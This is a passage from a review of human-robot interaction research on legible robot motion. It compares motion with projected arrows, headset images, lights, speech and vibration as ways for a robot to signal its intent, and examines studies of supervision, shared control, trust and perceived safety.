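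The robot recalculates its path as people move, which is seldom necessary when the goal is a cup on a table. It also gives more weight to a clear direction when it is still far from its customer compared with the other people it might be approaching.

Amirian and colleagues also cite research on restaurant robots in which tailoring a path to one observer helped that person infer the robot's goal more accurately but could make the goal harder for others to infer. A robot waiter may therefore have to choose between making its destination clear to the person it is serving and making it clear to everyone else in the room.

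## Comparison studies: motion against projections, augmented reality and lights

A robot can communicate its plans through its motion, or through signals such as arrows on the floor, images in a headset, lights, words or vibrations. People generally understand a robot's plan best from words or detailed images. Lights are less dependable, because people often don't know what they mean until they have seen them in use. It is still unclear how any of these signals compares with legible motion, since most of the experiments used a robot that moved normally.

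### What each channel can show

Legible motion needs no extra equipment, but it can convey little more than which of a few goals or sides the robot is heading for, and only once the robot starts moving. A display can show this earlier and add details that movement can't express, such as how long the robot will stay at a workstation.

| Channel | What it can show | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
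| Legible motion | Which of a few goals or sides the robot is heading for | A view of the robot and some idea of how it normally moves |
| Arrow projected on the floor | The next movement or turn | A clear view of the floor near the robot, without strong sunlight |
| Image in a headset or on a phone | An exact path, time, target or grasp | The device, with its images correctly lined up with the real scene |
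| Lights | A few states or directions | A view of the lights and knowledge of the code |
| Text or speech | Almost any short message | A shared language, and a readable screen or quiet surroundings |
| Vibration | A few distinct messages | A wearable device and knowledge of the code |

Szafir (2019), in *Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality*, points out that a robot can't always change its path to make its motion clearer in cluttered or changing surroundings. Sound is a poor choice in a noisy warehouse or for a loud flying robot. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) describes a headset display that shows a robot and its intended motion on the other side of a wall.

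### Images in a headset

Augmented reality adds computer images to a person's view of the real world. Szafir describes an experiment that Walker, Hedayati and colleagues published in 2018, in which 60 people shared several workstations with a flying robot. The robot had priority and interrupted anyone using a station it needed, so people who could tell where it would go next could plan their work around it.

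Everyone wore a headset, but one group saw no images in it. The researchers told this group that the robot always faced the way it was flying. Each of the other four groups saw one of these displays:

- the robot's planned path, marked with points that showed when it would arrive and leave
- an arrow showing its immediate movement
- virtual features that let the robot "look" where it was about to go
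- a small map showing where the robot was in relation to the person

People lost significantly less time to interruptions when the headset showed the path, arrow or gaze display than when it showed no images. The map made no significant difference (p = .104), probably because it showed the robot's current position and not its plan. The arrow and gaze displays saved time, but only the path display got significantly higher ratings for clear communication than the headset without images.

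Headset images can also help people cope with a robot's mistakes. In *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality*, Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues (2021) had 16 people hand a cube to a robot arm that moved in a straight line. The headset showed an outline of the cube where the robot had located it and a transparent gripper where the robot planned to grasp it. In half the conditions, the researchers shifted the robot's estimate of the cube's position by about 10 centimetres, so people had to move the cube to meet the gripper.

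With this added error, the robot failed to grasp the cube ten times without the images and four times with them. Without the added error, it failed four times both with and without the images. These counts are small, but the researchers also saw a difference in how people moved. People who saw the images quickly put the cube in the right place and held it still, while without the images they kept adjusting their hand as the arm approached.

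On a five-point scale, the images raised average ratings of trust from 3.06 to 3.94, understanding of the robot's goals from 3.59 to 4.50 and safety from 3.78 to 4.31. They also lowered mental load. The difference in fluency was not significant (p = .105), although the paper's conclusion lists fluency among the improvements. Some people found the images distracting when they didn't line up with the real cube.

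A phone is easier to provide than a headset, though the person has to hold it up and look through it. In a study described in NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes*, 58 people used a phone app to view a robot's destination, route and safety zone. They scored 86.5 percent on questions about what was happening and what would happen next. The account gives no score for people without the app, so it doesn't show how much the app helped.

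### Arrows and lights for passers-by

Most pedestrians don't have a headset, so a robot in a public space needs a signal that anyone can see. Hetherington, Croft and Van der Loos (2021), in *Hey Robot, Which Way Are You Going?*, compared green arrows projected on the floor with a pair of flashing orange lights. They showed 229 people videos of a wheeled robot that drove around an obstacle to a junction, paused for five seconds, and then turned or went straight on.

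Each signal showed the robot's immediate path, its next goal or both in sequence. People rated the robot's social acceptability by answering six questions on a five-point scale. When the robot went straight on, the arrows scored higher than the lights whichever kind of information they showed. The arrows also scored about one point higher than no signal, while the lights scored only slightly higher. When the robot turned, both signals scored significantly higher than no signal, by 0.9 points for the arrows and 0.7 for the lights. On turns, the arrows scored higher than the lights only when both showed the immediate path.

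When the lights signaled the next goal, they were at a disadvantage if the robot went straight on, because they stayed off at the junction, as a car's turn signals would. The comparison with no signal also favors the displays, because three of the six questions were about "the robot's communication", and a robot with no signal was unlikely to score well on those. Everyone also saw the videos without a signal first. The study supports arrows as the more acceptable of the two signals, but it didn't measure how quickly or accurately people guessed the robot's next move.

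Hetherington and colleagues chose arrows and lights because both had done well in earlier work. In a 2015 experiment by May and colleagues, for example, flashing lights communicated a robot's intention better than its gaze did. Hart and colleagues found the opposite in their hallway, where a head turn worked better than a turn signal. The difference may depend on how clear each team's lights and face were, or on whether people knew what the lights meant.

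### Lights that people have to learn

There is good evidence that light signals work better when people know what they mean. In *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability*, Fernandez, John and colleagues (2018) put lights on a robot as turn signals and had it drive towards people in a hallway. Some people first saw the robot signal and turn at the far end, without being told that this was a demonstration. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) reports that the robot came into conflict with people 90 percent of the time without the demonstration and 20 percent of the time with it.

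One demonstration was therefore enough for most people. But a robot in a public building would have to recognize each newcomer and turn in front of them before they needed to understand the signal. The demonstration may also have helped by showing people that the robot might change course.

A signal familiar from driving may not make sense on a robot. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared a light strip on a wheeled robot with a small humanoid that rode on top and used gestures, gaze and speech. They showed videos to 97 people online and the real robot to 139 visitors in a science museum. To announce a left turn, the robot either swept a yellow light along the strip or had the humanoid look and point left and say "Turning left."

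Only 33 percent of responses identified the light as announcing a turn, compared with 77 percent for the humanoid, even though people didn't have to say which way the robot would turn. Lights did much better at signaling errors, where 77 percent understood a pulsing red light and 91 percent understood the humanoid. On many other machines, red already means that something is wrong, but a moving yellow light has no fixed meaning away from the road. Robot lights also have no common standard, and *Human-Robot Communication* reports that the same combinations of light features can stand for different operating states.

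Much of the humanoid's advantage may have come from speech. When an object blocked the robot's path, 54 percent of people recognized a problem if the humanoid spoke, 28 percent if it used only gestures and gaze, and 77 percent with the red light.

Averaged across all messages, 65 percent of answers were correct online and 35 percent in the museum. Different people took part in each setting, and museum visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a reason to treat results from online videos as optimistic, especially for lights, for which it was largest.

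Signals that people haven't been taught can also fail at a workbench. In *It's your turn!* (2021), a robot arm in virtual reality moved some objects, and then the person was supposed to take over. The robot signaled this with an arm gesture, a light, both or neither. Between 20 and 40 percent of people understood immediately in the first round. The gesture and the light each did little better than no signal when used alone, but the combination did noticeably better. Some people who didn't understand waved the robot on or tried to move its arm, and people seemed to take a light on the gripper as a request to hand over an object.

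The position of a light may matter as well. LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues (2021) compared three light signals with three motion signals that a robot used to show it was about to move at a shared table. The light closest to the workspace tended to be the most noticeable and least confusing, according to the team's summary, *Robot Intent Signaling*. This was only a trend, but it makes sense because people looking at their own work are more likely to notice a light near their hands.

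### Body movement against words

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared the widest range of signals on a single robot. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, as it turned, passed a pedestrian, met one at a crosswalk or started to move. They predicted the robot's next action by choosing from six options. Spot signaled with its body, lights, text on a screen or speech. Its body signals included leaning towards a turn, reaching forward and bowing to let a pedestrian go first.

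People were right about 14 percent of the time with no signal, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 44 percent with body movement, 58 percent with lights, 82 percent with speech and 88 percent with text. Combining signals that agreed did not improve on the accuracy of lights, speech or text.

The experiment made text and speech especially easy to understand. A screen that read "turning left" nearly stated the answer, "Turn Left", and the researchers enlarged the screen so that viewers could read it. Someone approaching a real robot from the side might not see the text. The comparison still shows that people have little to infer when they can read or hear a plain statement of the robot's plan.

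Body movement made people more accurate but less confident. Average confidence was 4.2 out of 7 with body movement, 4.7 with no signal and above 5.5 with text or speech. Someone who guesses correctly but doubts the guess may wait for more evidence, just as some participants at the tea counter looked back at the robot. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the signals.

These results don't show which signal people understand soonest, because viewers answered only after each video, which lasted about ten seconds. Text could lose some of its advantage if people have to stop and read it. Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2015), in *Communicating directionality in flying robots*, did measure response time, and three of their signal designs made people faster and more accurate than no signal did. But their study doesn't show whether people understand a display sooner than legible motion.

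### Movement with a vibration message

In *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2020) tested what a message adds when a robot's movement is already informative. Twelve people repeatedly crossed paths with a wheeled robot at right angles and had to work out who should go first. In one condition, the robot only avoided collisions. In another, it predicted how the person would react to its movements and planned accordingly, so it slowed down earlier when it was going to give way. In the third, it planned the same way but could also send a message through a wearable vibration device.

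Three short pulses meant the person should go first, and one long vibration meant the robot would. The researchers taught everyone this code beforehand. People also had ten practice crossings in each condition, after which they learned what the robot had intended.

| | Collision avoidance only | Planned movement | Planned movement and vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| People passed in front when the robot meant to give way | 33% | 72% | 94% |
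| People passed in front when the robot meant to go first | 55% | 50% | 11% |
| Average walking distance when the robot meant to give way | 6.79 m | 6.62 m | 6.42 m |
| Average walking distance when the robot meant to go first | 6.91 m | 6.68 m | 6.64 m |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 3.33 | 4.58 | 6.58 |

When the robot planned to give way, its movement alone more than doubled the share of people who correctly went first (p = .005). When it planned to go first, the vibration changed what people did, but the movement hardly did. A robot that slows down early is visibly giving way, whereas one that keeps going may be taking priority or may not have detected the person.

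People's behaviour also affected what they could learn from the robot's movement. Bolder people walked on and discovered that the robot would slow down. More timid people kept their distance, so the robot sometimes did not need to slow down and they never saw the signal.

The vibration improved people's choices much more than it shortened their walk. When the robot planned to go first, the vibration shortened the walk by only another 4 centimetres on average. It had a large effect on trust, although the researchers measured trust with a single question. They didn't test vibration with plain collision avoidance, so it isn't clear whether the planned movement was still useful once people received the vibration.

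### When display and movement disagree

A robot's displays and movement can accidentally contradict each other. In some of Hetherington and colleagues' videos, the robot started to turn before its signal changed, and sometimes the lights flashed unexpectedly because it had revised its path. Contradictory cues also cause problems between people. In Hart and colleagues' field study, pedestrians had more conflicts with someone who looked one way and walked the other.

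Cohen and colleagues created such contradictions deliberately, for instance by showing text for a right turn while the body turned left. People were less confident when signals disagreed than when they agreed, and the drop was larger when body movement contradicted a light, text or speech than when two of those contradicted each other. But confidence was no lower than with no signal, and trust fell only slightly. Unlike someone about to step in front of the robot, the viewers had nothing at stake, and the paper doesn't report which of two conflicting signals they believed.

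Che and colleagues built a model of how people might weigh a message against what they see. It assumes that a message is most convincing when it arrives and then gradually loses its influence, because the robot may have changed its plan. If there are two equally likely intentions and the person has only the message to go on, the probability that the announced intention is still the real one is:

P = (A × exp(−t/M) + 1) ÷ (A × exp(−t/M) + 2)

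Here t is the time since the message, A sets how convincing the message is at first, and M sets how slowly its effect fades. If A is 8, for example, the probability starts at 0.90, falls to 0.80 after a time M and to 0.58 after 3M, and eventually approaches 0.5, as if there had been no message.

The full model combines this with evidence from the robot's movement. In one example, where the robot announces that it will go first but then slows down, the model predicts that the person believes the message at first and changes their mind as the robot slows. This is plausible, but Che and colleagues didn't test it by sending people false messages. If the prediction is right, a mistaken message is most dangerous just before an encounter, when the person has little time to notice that the robot is doing something else.

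### When movement is enough

These comparisons seldom tested motion that had been optimized for legibility. Spot followed the same route in every video of a given scenario and added only postures, which the researchers had not optimized for legibility. Newbury and colleagues' arm always moved in a straight line, and Walker and colleagues' flying robot only faced the way it was going. Che and colleagues' planned movement came closest to legible motion, but their planner didn't explicitly optimize legibility either. It is therefore too early to conclude that displays work better than legible motion.

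A fairer experiment would have a robot reach for the same cups by a direct path and a legible one, each with and without a projected arrow, and measure both coordination time and total task time. If people did equally well with the arrow on either path, the robot could avoid the legible path's detour.

Until someone runs that experiment, legible motion is a reasonable choice when the person can see the robot, there are only a few possible goals and the robot has room to move. A robot showing which side it will pass on in a hallway is a good example. A display adds more when the person needs information before the robot moves or can't see the robot. It can also show exactly where a gripper will close, or confirm that a robot driving straight ahead plans to go first.

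## Supervision and shared-control experiments: when people step in

In the main experiment on supervising a robot arm, people did not correct its mistakes any sooner when it moved legibly. Legible motion did help people who were steering an arm with the robot's assistance, as they eased off the controls more when they could see that the robot was heading for the right object. These results are compatible because people seem to need less evidence to let a robot carry on than to interrupt it.

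### Why legible motion should help a supervisor

A supervisor watches a robot work and steps in only when it seems about to make a mistake. If the robot's goal becomes clear early, the supervisor should be able to stop wrong movements sooner and have less reason to interrupt correct ones.

This would also help a robot that learns from corrections. Learning programs often treat a correction as a sign that the robot was wrong, and no correction as approval. So if the supervisor doesn't correct a mistake, the robot can learn to repeat it.

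However, a supervisor who has guessed the goal early may still wait to be surer.

### Correcting an arm that sorts shapes

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* tested the idea with 60 people from a university community. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a shape into the hole of the same colour. They could take hold of the arm and guide it at any time. When they let go, it carried on to the nearest hole.

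Half of the participants had a reliable robot, set to succeed in 75 percent of trials, and the other half had an unreliable one, set to succeed in 25 percent. In half of the planned failures, the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest for a spot near the right hole. Within each half of the participants, the arm moved legibly, predictably or illegibly, which made six groups of ten people.

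To encourage careful supervision, the researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn a bonus for each success. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan and everyone received the full bonus.

The researchers predicted that people would correct the robot earlier when it moved legibly, but they found no evidence for this. The table shows when people made their first correction in a trial.

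| Robot | Motion | Average time of first correction | Share of the path left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Legible | 13.60 s | 16.1% |
| Reliable | Predictable | 13.48 s | 14.2% |
| Unreliable | Legible | 14.79 s | 4.4% |
| Unreliable | Predictable | 14.30 s | 4.6% |

Legible motion also had no significant effect on how often people missed a needed correction or made an unnecessary one. The researchers acknowledge that, with only ten people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

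The task also gave legible motion little chance to help. When the arm was heading for a spot just beside the right hole, its general direction looked correct, and people could see the mistake only near the end. They had little reason to correct it early, because a correction just before the arm released the shape earned the same bonus. Waiting may even have saved effort, since the arm was closer to the right hole by then.

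People therefore mostly acted once any motion would have made the goal fairly obvious. Legible motion might have let them infer the goal several seconds earlier without changing when they acted. Participants were not asked what they thought the goal was, so the study can't show whether they guessed it sooner.

Legible motion may have affected the quality of corrections. With the unreliable robot, people who pushed harder or longer tended to place the shape slightly more precisely when the motion was predictable (a weak correlation of .18), but not when it was legible (.01). The researchers suggest using predictable motion for an unreliable robot to encourage careful corrections, but the difference between these correlations is limited evidence for that recommendation.

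### Reliable and unreliable robots

The robot's reliability had a clearer effect than its motion. With both legible and predictable motion, people corrected the reliable robot about a second earlier than the unreliable one. They also corrected the reliable robot in 9.8 percent of the trials in which it would have succeeded without help, compared with 2.0 percent for the unreliable robot (p = .017).

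The researchers had predicted the opposite because they thought people would trust a reliable robot and give it more time. They suggest that people instead expected more of the reliable robot and stepped in as soon as something seemed wrong, while giving the unreliable one the benefit of the doubt.

The timing has other possible explanations. People with the unreliable robot had to correct it in most trials, and although it was supposedly learning from them, it kept failing just as often. They may have become tired or discouraged. The averages also combine necessary and unnecessary corrections. Going by the reported rates, nearly a quarter of the corrections to the reliable robot were unnecessary, compared with about 1 percent for the unreliable one. The tests on timing treated trials by the same person as independent.

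The paper also reports that people missed 11.3 percent of needed corrections with the unreliable robot and 2.8 percent with the reliable one (p < .0001). This seems to support the explanation based on expectations, but these figures conflict with others in the paper.

The unreliable robot was due to fail in 48 of its 64 trials. If people had missed 11.3 percent of those failures, they would have left about five failures and nearly all 16 successes uncorrected. Failures would then have made up about a quarter of the uncorrected trials, but the paper reports 4.1 percent. For the reliable robot, the same calculation gives about 1 percent, while the paper reports 7.1 percent.

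Both conflicts disappear if the labels of the two measures were accidentally swapped. In that case, people missed 4.1 percent of needed corrections with the unreliable robot and 7.1 percent with the reliable one. The number of corrections also supports this explanation. People corrected the unreliable robot 1,411 times, but the total would have been only about 1,290 if they had missed 11.3 percent of its failures.

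If the labels were swapped, people missed more of the reliable robot's mistakes, as the researchers had predicted. But the evidence for this would be weak, because the difference was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each person's first eight trials. The swap would not affect the finding about unnecessary corrections or the lack of a significant effect of legible motion.

### What prompts a correction

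Three of the same researchers later looked for features of the robot's motion that predict when people will correct it (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*). They used 7,435 trials from 120 people, about twice as many as the original paper reports. They trained a model on seven features, including legibility, distance to the goal and efficiency, then removed one feature at a time to see how much worse its predictions became.

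Efficiency mattered most consistently. Whether the arm was heading straight for the right hole also mattered, mainly for corrections made before the last tenth of the path. The paper doesn't list legibility among the features whose removal made the predictions worse. Legibility could still have mattered, because the legibility score and the efficiency measure both come from comparing path lengths, so a model without one could have got much of the same information from the other.

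Many people waited until the very end to step in. Corrections before the 70 percent point of the path made up only 6.5 percent of the data, so Wang and colleagues did not examine them separately.

Another common reason people step in is that the robot stops making progress. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight experienced remote operators supervised simulated robots learning three tasks, and they tended to take over when progress stalled. Their corrections were better than what the robot was about to do in only 52 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the task and person.

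Stepping in earlier isn't always better, either. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could help once per tunnel by marking a place for the robot to go. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot time to free itself.

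The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much of the tunnel the robot explored. It covered more ground after help from experienced or intermediate users than on its own, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. There were only five experienced users, and they may have been better at choosing where to send the robot as well as when to step in. Still, a study that counts every earlier intervention as a success could be counting interruptions of a robot that was about to recover.

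### Noticing a mistake before acting on it

People can notice a robot's mistake well before they act on it. Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) studied this delay in *Mirror Eyes*, using a robot with eyes shown on a screen. Thirty-three people asked the robot to put an object on a plate and said "stop" if it was doing the wrong thing. The experimenters had the robot pick up the wrong object in some trials and take the right object to the wrong plate in others.

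The robot always turned its head and eyes towards the object or plate it was about to use. In one condition, its eyes also showed a reflection of that item. The arm moved with the same timing in both conditions, so the reflections gave people extra information without changing the motion.

People stopped the robot after 9.47 seconds on average with the reflections and 10.32 seconds without them (p < .05). But they could have stopped it much sooner when it was going to choose the wrong plate, because it looked at the plate long before its arm moved there. The fastest stop for this mistake came after 4.29 seconds with the reflections and 14.09 seconds without them.

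Krüger and colleagues had the impression from watching participants that most noticed the robot looking at the wrong plate but waited for the arm's movement to confirm it before saying "stop". They did not measure this. Waiting makes sense because a robot may look at a plate without intending to use it, and the researchers had told participants nothing about the eyes.

Studies of facial reactions also suggest that people notice mistakes before they report them. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), people's faces began to react, on average, almost exactly when the error became apparent, though the timing varied by a couple of seconds in either direction.

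Spoken reports come much later. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, had 28 people build a bench with a robot arm and then tell it how to pack objects into boxes. For half of them, the robot responded to a mistake only if they reported it. This group took an average of 11.22 seconds to report a mistake during assembly and 6.74 seconds during packing. They may have been slower during assembly because they had their own work to do.

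For the other half, the robot also monitored their faces and speech. If it detected a possible reaction to an error, it asked whether everything was going well. During assembly, it detected these reactions after 7.70 seconds on average, while explicit reports from the same group took 9.77 seconds. The two times did not differ significantly during packing.

Some of the delay came from reluctance to report mistakes, not from difficulty understanding the robot. One participant had not planned to report a mistake because they weren't sure the robot could fix it, and another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had done something wrong. Legible motion can help people notice a mistake sooner, but it does little to reduce this reluctance.

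### Steering an arm with the robot's help

In shared autonomy, the person is already steering the robot and has to decide when to stop. The robot infers from the person's commands which object they want and helps them reach it. If two objects lie in almost the same direction, moving straight toward one doesn't show the person which object the robot has inferred, so they keep steering to be safe.

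In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the robot makes its inference visible by picking, at each moment, the movement a with the highest score:

Score(a) = λ × [ log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | rival goal) ] − D(a)

P(a | goal) is the probability that a person who wanted that goal would steer in direction a. The rival is whichever other goal would best explain the same movement. D(a) is the distance left to the inferred goal after the movement, and λ sets the weight given to legibility. If λ is 0, the robot takes the direct route.

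The arm's actual motion is a mixture of the two commands:

Motion = β × (person's command) + (1 − β) × (robot's command)

The person's share of control, β, starts at 0.6 and can fall to 0.2 as the robot's confidence rises and the arm nears the inferred goal. If the person lets go of the controls, the robot takes over completely.

Twenty people first tried this in a simulation with two nearby goals. They completed five trials at each of three settings. Halfway through each trial, the simulation paused and they reported whether the robot had understood them and which goal it had inferred. After another trial at each setting, they rated the robot.

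| | Standard (λ = 0) | Medium legibility (λ = 5) | High legibility (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Correctly named the goal it had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness (1 to 10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration (1 to 10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With standard assistance, people did little better than guessing between the two goals. Medium legibility was enough to remove almost all of this uncertainty. Both legible settings also significantly reduced control effort (how hard people pushed the stick on average), by about 47 percent. The high setting did not reduce effort significantly more than the medium one. Some people found the high setting clearer but too assertive, and preferred the medium one.

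The researchers then tested a real arm with 15 people, who each made ten reaches towards one of two small boxes. Legible motion reduced control effort by 27 percent (p = .004). Average ratings rose from 5.08 to 8.25 for intuitiveness and from 5.28 to 8.17 for collaboration.

Legible motion also made the average reach 12 percent slower (11.13 seconds instead of 9.91) because the arm took a longer path at a limited speed. The reported test statistic (W = 0) implies that no participant was faster on average with legible motion.

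The extra time may also exaggerate the saving in effort. Control effort in the simulation was an average over the whole trial, so a longer trial with the same total steering would score lower. If the experiment with the real arm used the same measure, total steering fell by about 18 percent, not 27. That would still be a worthwhile saving for people with motor impairments, whom the system is meant to help, and they may care more about effort than about an extra second.

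### Displays and exaggerated assistance

People also intervene less when a screen shows them what the robot has inferred. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) displayed the robot's confidence in each possible goal as a percentage. The 25 participants in an online test were more likely to let the robot continue when they could see these percentages. Ten people who steered a real robot arm also gave it fewer commands with the display (p < .005).

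According to the paper, people were also more likely to intervene when the robot had inferred the wrong goal. The evidence for this is less direct, because the statistical tests it reports cover only the overall reduction in people's input.

Hoegerman and colleagues then changed how the robot interpreted people's commands. People have little reason to keep steering once they see that the robot has the right goal, so the robot treated continued steering as a sign that its goal was wrong and letting go as a sign that it was right. Twelve people needed fewer commands with this version than with the display alone. The same idea might improve *Legible Shared Autonomy*, whose method of inferring goals doesn't account for how people respond to legible motion.

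*Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022) describes an earlier system that exaggerated the arm's motion for a different reason, which was to teach people to steer in ways the robot could interpret more easily. If a soup can stood to the left of a notepad, for example, steering well to the left made it clear that the person wanted the can. The robot demonstrated this by moving the arm further to the left while it helped.

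Of the nine people who used this version, eight adapted within one or two attempts. The ninth was often confused and pushed the opposite way to cancel the robot's help. People changed their steering very little when the objects were in a new arrangement and the robot gave no help. Jonnavittula and Losey suggest that people may have seen no need to exaggerate when the arm was only following their commands.

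### Letting go and stepping in

People in the shared-autonomy studies decided when to stop steering a robot arm, while supervisors in the correction study decided when to step in. Letting go of the arm saves effort immediately, and the person can start steering again if the robot goes wrong. Stepping in takes effort, and an early correction may turn out to be unnecessary.

If the robot's motion makes a supervisor 88 percent sure that it is heading for the wrong hole, as in the earlier two-cup example, correcting it immediately carries a 12 percent risk of interrupting a correct movement. If the supervisor can correct it just as easily three seconds later, waiting avoids most of that risk. But 88 percent confidence that the robot is heading for the right object may be enough for someone deciding whether to relax their grip on a joystick.

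The scenes also differed. The shared-autonomy studies used two objects in nearly the same direction, where legible motion can help most. The correction study had four holes for each shape, and half of the planned failures were near misses that early motion could hardly reveal. These differences in the scenes may explain the results just as well as whether people were letting go of control or stepping in.

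To test whether legible motion leads people to step in sooner, researchers could have them supervise a robot whose only mistakes are choosing the wrong target. The task could make late corrections harder, for example by having the robot start gluing as soon as it arrives. Researchers would also need to record what people think the goal is separately from when they step in. If people guessed the goal sooner but still waited, legible motion would have helped them recognize it, and the delay would come from their decision about when to step in.

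In shared autonomy, the important untested case is a robot that is confident about the wrong goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* warns that legible motion could make the mistake more obvious but also harder to override. Once β has fallen to 0.2, the person's steering contributes only a fifth of the motion. If they steer directly away from the wrong object and both commands are at full speed, the arm keeps moving towards it at 60 percent of full speed until their steering lowers the robot's confidence. Seeing the mistake early would be less useful if the person couldn't stop it straight away.

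## Questionnaire evidence: trust, comfort and perceived safety

People give poor ratings to robots that move erratically, but there is little evidence that they trust a legible robot more than an efficient one. Legible motion affects people's behavior more consistently than it affects their sense of safety or reported trust. People who find a robot's movements easy to follow tend to report trusting it more and feeling safer, but this doesn't show that legible motion caused those feelings.

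### Ratings compared with behavior

| Task | Motions compared | Ratings | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling tea orders | Legible and predictable | No significant difference in trust or safety | Earlier guesses with legible motion |
| Pouring from cups | Legible and predictable | Higher fluency and capability with legible motion | No clear difference in timing |
| Passing in a hallway | Social momentum and functional | Higher competence with social momentum, same discomfort | Earlier conflict resolution and smoother walking with social momentum |
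| Passing while distracted | Social momentum and functional | No significant difference | Earlier conflict resolution and smoother walking with social momentum |
| Steering an arm | Legible and efficient assistance | Much higher intuitiveness and collaboration with legible assistance | Less control effort with legible assistance |

The gap in ratings was larger when functional motion was erratic. At the tea counter, the difference in ratings between functional motion and the other two types was much clearer than the difference between legible and predictable motion. The hallway robot's functional motion was not erratic in this way, since the robot drove fairly directly and avoided collisions.

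The two clear gains for legible over efficient motion, in pouring and steering, were in ratings of the teamwork or the robot's abilities. *Legible Shared Autonomy* measured how intuitive people found the robot and how well they felt they had collaborated with it, but not whether they trusted it. The hallway experiments had no trust scale either.

Closely related questions can give different results. In the first hallway study of *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, people thought the robot was significantly more likely to bump into them with functional motion than with social momentum, but their average discomfort was almost identical with the two motions.

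Later papers sometimes describe the evidence on trust as stronger than it is. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* cites the tea-order experiment for the claim that legible motion can improve trust. But trust in that experiment did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion, so it supports the claim at most for a comparison with functional motion. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review of humanoid robot research, describes the experiment more cautiously, reporting that people inferred the goal sooner but did not feel safer.

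### Feeling safe when a robot crosses your path

The same correction paper cites a 2012 experiment for the claim that legible motion can make people feel safer. In the experiment, reported in *Influence of Legibility on Perceived Safety in a Virtual Human-Robot Path Crossing Task*, Lichtenthäler, Lorenz and Kirsch showed 18 people videos filmed from the viewpoint of someone walking through a laboratory. A wheeled robot without a head or eyes approached from the left, the right or the front. It used either a standard navigation program, which treated the person as an obstacle, or a human-aware one, which was designed to keep out of the person's way.

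Each video paused partway through, and participants predicted the robot's speed and direction. After watching the rest, they rated how well the robot had met their expectations and how anxious, agitated and surprised they felt. The average of the last three ratings measured perceived safety, with lower scores meaning people felt safer.

People felt safer with the human-aware program than with the standard one, with average ratings of 1.77 and 2.21 out of 5, where lower means safer (p < .05). But they weren't significantly better at predicting its movements, getting both speed and direction right in 29.6 percent of the human-aware videos and 22.2 percent of the standard ones. Ratings for meeting expectations were nearly the same, at 2.69 and 2.59 out of 5.

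The predictions were unlikely to differ between the two programs, because the videos paused just as the programs began to behave differently. After the pause, when the robot came from the side, it stopped to let the person pass under the human-aware program but crossed in front of them under the standard one. People may therefore have felt safer because the robot gave way, whether or not they could predict that it would.

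Lichtenthäler and colleagues combined the data from both programs and found that people felt somewhat safer after a correct prediction (|r| = .22) and when the robot met their expectations (|r| = .29). They concluded that legibility is a prerequisite for perceived safety, but these correlations account for only about 5 and 8 percent of the variation in the safety scores.

Part of the link may also come from the safety scale itself, because someone who predicts the wrong movement is likely to be surprised, and surprise makes up a third of the score. If a wrong prediction raised surprise by one point, the average would be a third of a point worse, even if the person felt no more anxious or agitated.

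Lichtenthäler and Kirsch (2014), in *Goal-Predictability vs. Trajectory-Predictability*, later avoided this problem by asking about surprise separately. Their analysis used data from 16 people who had watched simulated videos of a robot crossing a person's path on its way to one of three tables. Before the paths crossed, participants guessed which table the robot was heading for and how it would change direction. Afterwards they rated the robot's safety, comfort and reliability.

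| What participants got right | Correlation with safety | With comfort | With reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's goal | −.08 | .03 | .001 |
| Its change of direction | .24 | .23 | .28 |

Guessing the table correctly, the measure closest to the usual meaning of legibility, was not significantly related to any of the ratings. Guessing the robot's next movement was, but only weakly. This fits the hallway results, where people also seemed to care more about how the robot would pass them than where it was going.

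The videos complicate this interpretation. In some, the robot could collide with the person or spin around. Few people would expect such behavior, and most would find it unsafe, so wrong predictions and low ratings could both have come from the robot's bad driving. Both analyses also treated repeated answers from the same people as independent, which makes weak correlations look more certain than they are.

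### Trust between people reaching for objects

Other evidence linking legible movement to trust comes from an experiment without a robot. In *Investigating Non-Verbal Cues in Cluttered Environments* (2024), Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues had 44 people at the University of Nevada, Reno work in pairs to organize a crowded table. The partners sat opposite each other, and each received the number of the next object to pick up. They did one round with 20 objects lying flat and another with 40, some of them on stands, and rated each other after each round.

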